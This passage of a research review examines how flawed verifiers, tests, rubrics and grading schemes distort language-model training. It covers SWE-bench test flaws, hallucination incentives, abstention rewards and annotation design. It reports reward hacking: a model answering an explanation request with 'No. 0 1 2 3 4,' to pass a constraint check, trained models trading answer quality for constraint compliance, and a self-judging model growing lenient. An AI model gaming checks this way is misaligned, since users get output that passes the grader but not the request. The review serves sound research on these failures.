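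The main experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps. Zhang repeated it with two other small model families and doubled the length of training, and still found no increase in wrong programs. Larger models with more training may behave differently, as OLMo 3.1 did on the trains.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests why such studies disagree. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of checker errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

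Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that earned a reward. This share fell to 2.5% during training when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but ended at 16% on average when it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a reward for answering "10" to one problem makes "10" more likely on others too. If the checker rejects "10" on those problems, training makes it less likely again. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

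The increase to 16% is uncertain because the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. The size of the training steps also affected whether wrong answers became more or less common, though they were consistently more common when more problems shared them.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the larger experiments. The word "Certainly" worked on every sum, and listing the trains worked on every train task. But a weak test for one Python problem accepts a wrong program only for that problem, so the policy has no general trick to learn.

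Developers may not notice either kind of error from the training data alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that developers generally cannot detect accepted errors from what they observe during training. In Zhang's experiment, someone who saw only the rewards would have thought the models trained on the original tests were clearly better. Detecting the errors requires extra information about which responses are correct, such as from an audit.

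### Passing the tests and getting merged

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into the code. They usually want the change to pass the tests, but they also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code without seeing the tests, and its change counts as correct if all the tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

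For 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

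OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. This helps a model pass tests that require a name the problem doesn't mention, so on those problems the tests measure memory as well as programming skill.

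The same tests also accept code that maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may differ for current models. METR also notes that the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer could have revised the change after feedback.

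Maintainers may reject a change for reasons other than its being wrong, so not all of these rejections are false positives in the usual sense. A clumsy but working change is correct if the task is only to fix the bug, but not if the task is to write something the project will accept. There is also direct evidence that the tests accept wrong code: Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a change that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

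Newer benchmarks address a broader question. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one that grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that covers behaviour, style and the project's conventions.

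A rubric is still narrower than a maintainer's decision, because the maintainer has to write it before seeing the change. A model could meet every item and still add something the maintainer had not thought to forbid.

### Following the constraint but not the request

Some checks test only the form of a response. IFBench, a test of instruction following, takes an ordinary request and adds a constraint that a program can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the response had to include exactly five numbers. Without this constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation, which language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With it, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but the judges rated it 2 out of 10.

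The researchers then trained five small models with the check as the reward. The average share of constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%, but the quality of their answers fell for all five, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Constraints can make a good answer harder to write, but most of the quality lost under the ordinary reward was avoidable. Yoon and colleagues tested a reward that also covers the request, by adding a bonus for responses that were about as likely under the untrained model with the request alone as with the constraints included. An answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so it would normally miss the bonus. With this reward, the models met 35% of the constraints, fewer than under the ordinary reward, and their average quality was 4.59, slightly above where it had started.

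### Checking a text item by item

A rubric can cover both the constraint and the request by listing them as separate items. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one language model turned each prompt into a checklist and another judged each item. The reward was the share of items the response met. For example, if a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these gets two thirds of the reward. This training improved accuracy on IFEval, another test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points.

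Checklists help because a judge's random mistakes on separate items partly cancel out. Checklists also let the policy learn from nearly correct responses. But partial credit rewards incomplete answers, and a lenient judge makes this worse. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of the items a response fails and rejects 10% of the items the response meets. A perfect response then averages 0.90. A response that meets nine of ten items averages (9 × 0.90 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.83, even if the missing item is the correct dose of a drug.

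The judge's mistakes can also grow during training. Dash and colleagues used the same model to write and judge responses, so training changed both abilities at once. The model could then get more reward by becoming a more lenient judge. After 400 steps, its accuracy on IFEval had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers could limit this by also training the model on examples with known correct verdicts and penalising it for approving too many responses.

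A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rubric training in which a weak judge of medical answers made more mistakes as training went on. The share of newly credited rubric items that the response did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to meet the rubric's items, but the rubric left out part of what makes an answer good.

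## Why does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

Grading against an answer key usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, but users also need to know whether the model has any basis for its answer. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday would usually prefer "I don't know" to an invented date. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact.

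### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has probability p of answering correctly. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is:

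p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and subtracts L points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right averages p − (1 − p)L points by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). For answering to raise the expected score only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set L = t / (1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure averages −0.6 and would score higher by abstaining.

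| Answering pays above | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question, abstaining in seven and guessing in one. If the guess is right, GRPO makes guessing more likely. If it is wrong, all eight responses get a reward of 0, so GRPO changes nothing. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers raises the expected reward for guessing further.

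### Errors that start in pretraining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains separately why hallucinations arise and why they persist. The first explanation concerns pretraining, which happens before anyone grades the model's answers.

Their proof connects writing statements to judging them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal share of random false ones and asks of each, "Is this valid?" Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The theorem is:

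error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration: it is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text it learns from.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement little probability. A calibrated model still gives the right total probability to the statements below the threshold, but few of them are true, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

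For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the error rate in judging is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is how often a random date would be wrong.

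A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because that phrase is rare in real text. Pretraining trains a model to match real text, so it discourages this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many other facts the model has never seen.

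Other errors have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question doesn't depend on a rare fact, but counting letters is hard for models because they process text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Why guessing survives later training

This first explanation involves no grading, so it doesn't depend on the format gap. In the second, which does involve grading, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers choose models and training methods by scores that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than a fair reply with made-up facts would get.

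*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first received the questions alone, then with a statement that abstaining would earn nothing.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
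| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No credit for abstaining | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No credit for abstaining | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy once both models have a reason to guess.

This shows that accuracy can favour the model that guesses more, but not that grading made o4-mini guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. But the chart shows the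 combined effect of that whole training stage, which may also have taught the model a confident tone because people preferred it.

### Can a language model know when to abstain?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text and cannot detect internally when it lacks a fact. Rewards might teach it to write "I don't know" in some contexts, but not to recognise when that is the right answer. They conclude that only an outside system that checks claims against a trusted source can eliminate hallucinations.

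Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This proves that a system can avoid hallucinating, but the program relies on a database, much as Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend.

The SimpleQA figures are better evidence against the claim that models can't tell when to abstain. With the question alone, 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right. With no credit for abstaining, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. This is useful even if the model doesn't understand its own ignorance. But it still got 20.8% of the questions wrong when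 it was free to abstain, so the signal it relied on was far from perfect.

A narrower objection concerns how the mathematics defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 theorem lets researchers define errors as they like, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

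According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, the problem won't disappear as models learn more, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. In their 2026 paper, they tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

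| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated: without → with safeguard | Net score, rule stated: without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every net score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

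Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, and that some mistakes do more harm than others. A made-up meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which can be more useful than either a bare date or no answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

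Training experiments give more direct evidence that right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing. In a pilot study for *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward made a model more accurate, even on tasks unlike those in training, but the model stopped abstaining altogether.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It answered about 49% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before. The model may therefore have lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

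A second model, Granite-3.3-2B, was harder to control. It almost never abstained when the penalty for abstaining was 0.5 points, but abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3 points. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone did not reduce hallucinations, because the untrained model answered "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

Penalising wrong answers can make a model collapse into always abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0, a model that is right 30% of the time averages −0.4 by answering, so early training favours abstaining. Once the model abstains in every response to a question, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no learning signal from that question. The model may then never learn to solve it, even if it could have. *KARL* reports such collapses, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both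 the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives them mathematically as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

Two recent methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p for abstaining, where p is the model's estimated chance of success. It then adjusts the abstention reward if the model abstains too often or too rarely. Before that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward in both methods only when p is above 50%. The threshold is the same with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Varying the reward strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very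 hard ones, but it doesn't make the model more cautious when mistakes are more harmful.

In another approach, the model gives an answer and states its confidence in it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes a method by Damani and colleagues (2025) that rewards correctness and subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it states 90%.

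The reward for correctness has to outweigh the penalty. If the penalty counted double, a model with a 25% chance of being right would average −0.125 at best by trying to answer correctly. It could get 0, and be perfectly calibrated, by deliberately giving useless wrong answers and stating 0% confidence.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a benchmarking firm, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In October 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis reported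 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a model with a high rate may still have answered most questions correctly. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The net scores and hallucination rates imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus 5.5 answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus 5.5 is more accurate, but Carbon leads 54 to 48 if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Carbon leads whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

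How often models guess can also change quickly within one company. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, but the questions have since changed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. AA-Omniscience now counts toward Artificial Analysis' overall model ranking, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of Argon's rise in that ranking to fewer hallucinations. Developers can therefore improve their position on at least one prominent leaderboard by reducing guesses, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped.

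The range from 4% to 59% shows that strong models can differ widely in how often they guess. It doesn't show why, because the models may differ in training data, rewards and how they respond to the test's instructions.

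## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

A wider question can remove a systematic error, but people often answer it less consistently. Suppose annotators rate replies on a five-point scale. Their answers to a narrow question are 0.1 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their answers to a wide question are right on average, but have a standard deviation of 0.6. If n people label each reply independently, the average of their labels has a mean squared error of:

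narrow: 0.1² + 0.3² / n

wide: 0.6² / n

| Labels per reply | Error with the narrow question | Error with the wide question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| 27 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The wide question gives a smaller error than the narrow one only with more than 27 labels per reply. If each wide answer takes three times as long, that threshold rises to 33, because the time needed for 33 wide labels is enough to collect 99 narrow ones.

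Few developers collect 27 labels for one reply, but a reward model learns from many replies at once. If the narrow question makes people overrate every reply with a friendly opening, one label on each of 1,000 such replies will average out most of the noise in how friendly openings are rated, but not the bias. A wide question can therefore be worth asking even with a single label per reply, when the errors follow a shared pattern.

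### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm assumes

A developer can also keep the answer format but change how people choose their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with clips of a delivery game, steering one group toward judging by partial return (the points collected) and another by regret (the points lost compared with the best play). They then learned rewards from the preferences and measured how often those rewards led to nearly perfect play. A "yes" in the table's middle columns means a statistically significant shift.

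| What the researchers changed | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen displayed the figure for each clip | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both |
| People learned to calculate the figure | Yes | Yes | Only for regret |
| People learned it in one game and judged another | Yes | No | Yes, for both |
| Only the wording of the question | Yes, but small | No | Yes, for both |

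The first experiment had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten. The first is a proof of concept, because displaying the figures requires the true rewards, which a developer doesn't have.

In the wording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which "reflects better decision-making". The researchers also tried the regret wording in a game with tunnels that dropped the vehicle at a random place. It again had no significant effect on people's judgements, and it improved the learned rewards only when there were many preferences to learn from. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it moved them significantly toward regret instead. Wording can change labels, but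 the researchers could not reliably predict how.

Training people to follow regret didn't carry over to a second game, perhaps because calculating it tired them. They reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to follow partial return. They also had less room to improve, since even untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express their goals without changing the goals. That is plausible in a game whose scoring rules everyone has just learned, but real annotators bring their own goals, which training can override. If a developer teaches annotators to pick the reply with fewer factual errors, an annotator who notices that the more accurate reply is cruel can no longer record that concern. Labels become more consistent whether training clarifies people's judgements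 or replaces them, so we can't tell from consistency which has happened.

People who had learned to calculate partial return followed that formula more closely, but the rewards learned from their labels led to worse play than rewards learned from untrained people's labels, perhaps because partial return doesn't distinguish steps toward the goal from steps away. A developer should therefore judge such training by how well the resulting policy does its task, not just by how closely the labels fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of label, because each contains information the other lacks.

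Each annotator needs a training session and experiences some fatigue. Annotators still can't judge anything the clip leaves out. Most chat models wouldn't benefit, since the two formulas differ only when a task has several steps.

### Letting annotators record a draw

Another approach is to give labelers more ways to answer. Letting them choose among several candidate labels reduced the confusion in ImageNet, and having them judge advice after later turns made the advice more useful. Adding a tie option to forms that compare two replies takes less work.

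Tied comparisons can teach a model to ignore a feature. Suppose accurate replies in a dataset also contain more emojis, so the model learns to favour emojis. More labels of the same kind won't correct this, because emojis do predict the preferred reply. But a developer can add pairs of the same reply with and without emojis, and label each version as preferred half the time. The training loss on such a pair is smallest when the model scores both versions equally.

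*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter language model that recommended hotels. A hotel's true quality depended mainly on its price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were associated with better hotels in the training data but with worse hotels in the test. The researchers created ties by replacing these seven details in the description of the better hotel.

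Some draws taught the model much more than others. If the model scores both versions equally, the pair changes nothing, so the researchers picked the draws whose two versions the model scored most differently. With 500 draws picked this way, the model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random draws. In a second task, where emojis misled the model about which reply was safe, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

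These results are for trained policies, but on tasks where a program could guarantee that only irrelevant details changed. Removing flattery from a real reply may also make it less kind or less clear. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable draws from ordinary data. Like a penalty on agreement, the method requires the developer to know already which habit to remove.

*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for edited images, treats many of the overall draws that annotators report as cases where the two images have opposite strengths. One image may follow the instruction better while the other looks better. *EditReward* turns each such draw into two training examples with opposite winners, and reports steadier training as a result.

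Including draws doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) compared including and excluding them when training world models, which predict how an environment will change, and found a small, inconsistent effect. Those draws were pairs of equally inaccurate predictions that nobody had chosen to differ in a misleading feature. This may explain why the result differs from that of the hotel task.

### Recording whether either answer is any good

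A draw still doesn't show whether both replies are good or both are useless. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form with a fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge". The option combines two situations, since an annotator who can't judge a reply hasn't found anything wrong with it. The researchers used the form to audit finished models, so it gives no evidence about training on such answers.

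It isn't clear how much a policy gains when developers know the quality of a pair. *AIR* (2025) compared training pairs with similar score differences but different overall quality. Pairs with a high-scoring winner improved results by an average of 9.35 points across several benchmarks, compared with pairs with a low-scoring winner. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found a much weaker effect with 2,000 pairs per group. Good pairs did slightly better with one base model and slightly worse with another. But the two responses in each of those pairs had the same score, so the labels contained little preference for the models to learn. Neither experiment tested whether a "both bad" button would improve a policy.

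*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) provides more direct evidence that absolute labels help reward models. It trained models to give a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, then added a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" to the responses in each preference pair. These labels pushed bad responses toward ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones toward 4 to 6, and good ones toward 7 to 9. The training data then distinguished a pair of bad responses from a pair of good ones, which preferences alone had not done.

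The extra labels cut a 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.62% to 5.18%. The model's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, but its average over four benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. The researchers suspect the drop came from noise in the quality labels, which were mostly produced by a language model with light human correction. When people labelled role-playing conversations more carefully, a smaller model improved on every measure. For example, its top-scoring response was good in 50.7% of cases, up from 49.4%.

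The main experiments tested reward models and did not train a policy with them. Each response also needs a second label, and an annotator who misses a factual error will still call the response good.

### Learning from repairs

An annotator who marks what is wrong with a reply gives a model far more to learn from than one who only picks the better of two. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare two long answers and mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. The model that had written the answers then revised the disliked passages one by one. Each revision produced a new preference pair, in which the revised version was preferred to the one before it.

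With the extra work, annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only slightly more than the 419 for a plain comparison, because they spent most of the time reading. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different versions of this data, and people then compared the resulting models. The ratings below work like chess ratings.

| Training data | Rating from human comparisons |
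|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Repaired answers, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Original answer against the fully repaired one | 1612 |
| Each version against the next | 1634 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 169-point lead means winning about 73% of comparisons. But the ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Imitating the repaired answers didn't help on its own, so the improvement seems to come from contrasting better and worse versions of an answer.

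The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' question, because the new pairs also contained different text. Each new pair compared an answer with its repaired version, instead of with another unrepaired answer as in ordinary comparisons. The method also can't fix an error that no annotator marked or that the language model failed to repair.

Users already edit a model's replies for their own purposes, so these corrections cost the developer nothing. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edited email gives three kinds of training signal. A model can imitate the edited text, learn that it is better than the original, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. Each has a weakness. For example, if a user fixes only the worst paragraph, a model that imitates the result also copies the paragraphs the user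 left alone. A preference label is still correct in that case, as long as the edited email is better than the original.

Misra and colleagues trained policies in several of these ways and chose among them during use, based on how much editing each one's output needed. In two tests with simulated users, this did better than relying on any one signal. Real users may miss an error or decide it isn't worth fixing, so an email with mistakes can go unedited and look perfect.

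Even good examples can fail to show a model what to avoid. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a model that learned to edit from human examples. The model often left the text unchanged, though none of the examples did. Its developers had to add pairs that ranked a real edit above an unchanged copy.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

In mathematics, developers can grade the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that labels on final answers were enough to get the answers right, but getting the steps right too required either labels on each step or a reward model that imitated such labels. Among their best models' correct answers, 3.4% had faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

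OpenAI applied the idea on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), collecting about 800,000 labels on individual solution steps. Given 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Labelling every step requires people who can follow the mathematics. Steps can also be correct but useless, so a series of correct steps may still not solve the problem.

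Many proofs have no final number to match against a key, so someone has to judge the whole argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade complete proofs and list their faults. A grader can give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that aren't there, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the listed faults were real. It then used the grader to reward a model that writes proofs. With a lot of computation per problem, the resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

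This verification question is close to the task question, but the model answering it can still be wrong. If the grader and the writer miss the same errors, training can reinforce them. A grader can also become more lenient during training, as Dash and colleagues' grader did. A formal proof checker avoids both problems if the formal statement is correct.

### Trusting only the rejections

Developers can also keep a narrow check and draw fewer conclusions from it. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in reliability for two small models before training.

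| Check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, three sets of programming problems | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Rules for logic puzzles | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| A language model looking for errors in mathematics | 44–46% | 9–13% |

By design, the tests and rules rejected only wrong answers. At least 95% of the answers the language model rejected were wrong.

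Xu and colleagues' method makes rejected answers less likely and doesn't directly reward accepted ones. It treats accepted answers as unlabelled, much as Open Images treats a class nobody has checked as unknown. A model that learns only what to avoid may move to a new kind of mistake, so the method penalizes a rejected answer less once that answer has become less likely than it was before training. It also scales each update by the share of accepted answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are accepted, the update has a quarter of its full weight, and if none are, the model learns nothing from that problem.

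The researchers compared this with GRPO, which rewards every accepted answer. The table gives the share of competition programming problems in the CodeContests dataset that the smaller model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
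| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Negative-only training also had the best average across all five benchmarks with 16 attempts, for both models. But it barely improved first attempts on CodeContests and made them slightly worse on another programming benchmark. Solving a problem once in 512 attempts helps a user only if something can pick out the right attempt, and the narrow check can't do that reliably.

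The method also needs a check that catches many errors and rejects only wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, where the check caught about a tenth of the errors, GRPO slightly outperformed the method with the larger model. Tests as flawed as some of those in SWE-bench Verified would reject correct programs, and negative-only training would then suppress them.

### Testing the labels and the checker before training

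Before paying for labels that answer a wider question, a developer can test whether the wording systematically changes annotators' verdicts. Suppose annotators judge the same 1,000 replies using both the narrow and the wide question, and their verdict changes on 200. If the changes were only noise and neither question favoured a verdict, about 100 would go each way. A split of 125 to 75 would be very unlikely by chance and would indicate a systematic difference.

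Some developers already collect data that could show where scores and comparisons disagree. In the human evaluations for *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, the same annotators scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then compared them, with draws allowed. Cohere used these data to rank finished models. Answering one question can influence the answer to the other, so a cleaner test would ask them at separate times or vary their order.

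Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing labels by repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the options. They acknowledge that testing every label this way would cost too much, and propose testing a small subset. No one yet knows how large that subset must be. Developers can't simply recruit consistent annotators instead, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in the study's data. Repetition can't detect a person who always reads "helpful" as "reassuring".

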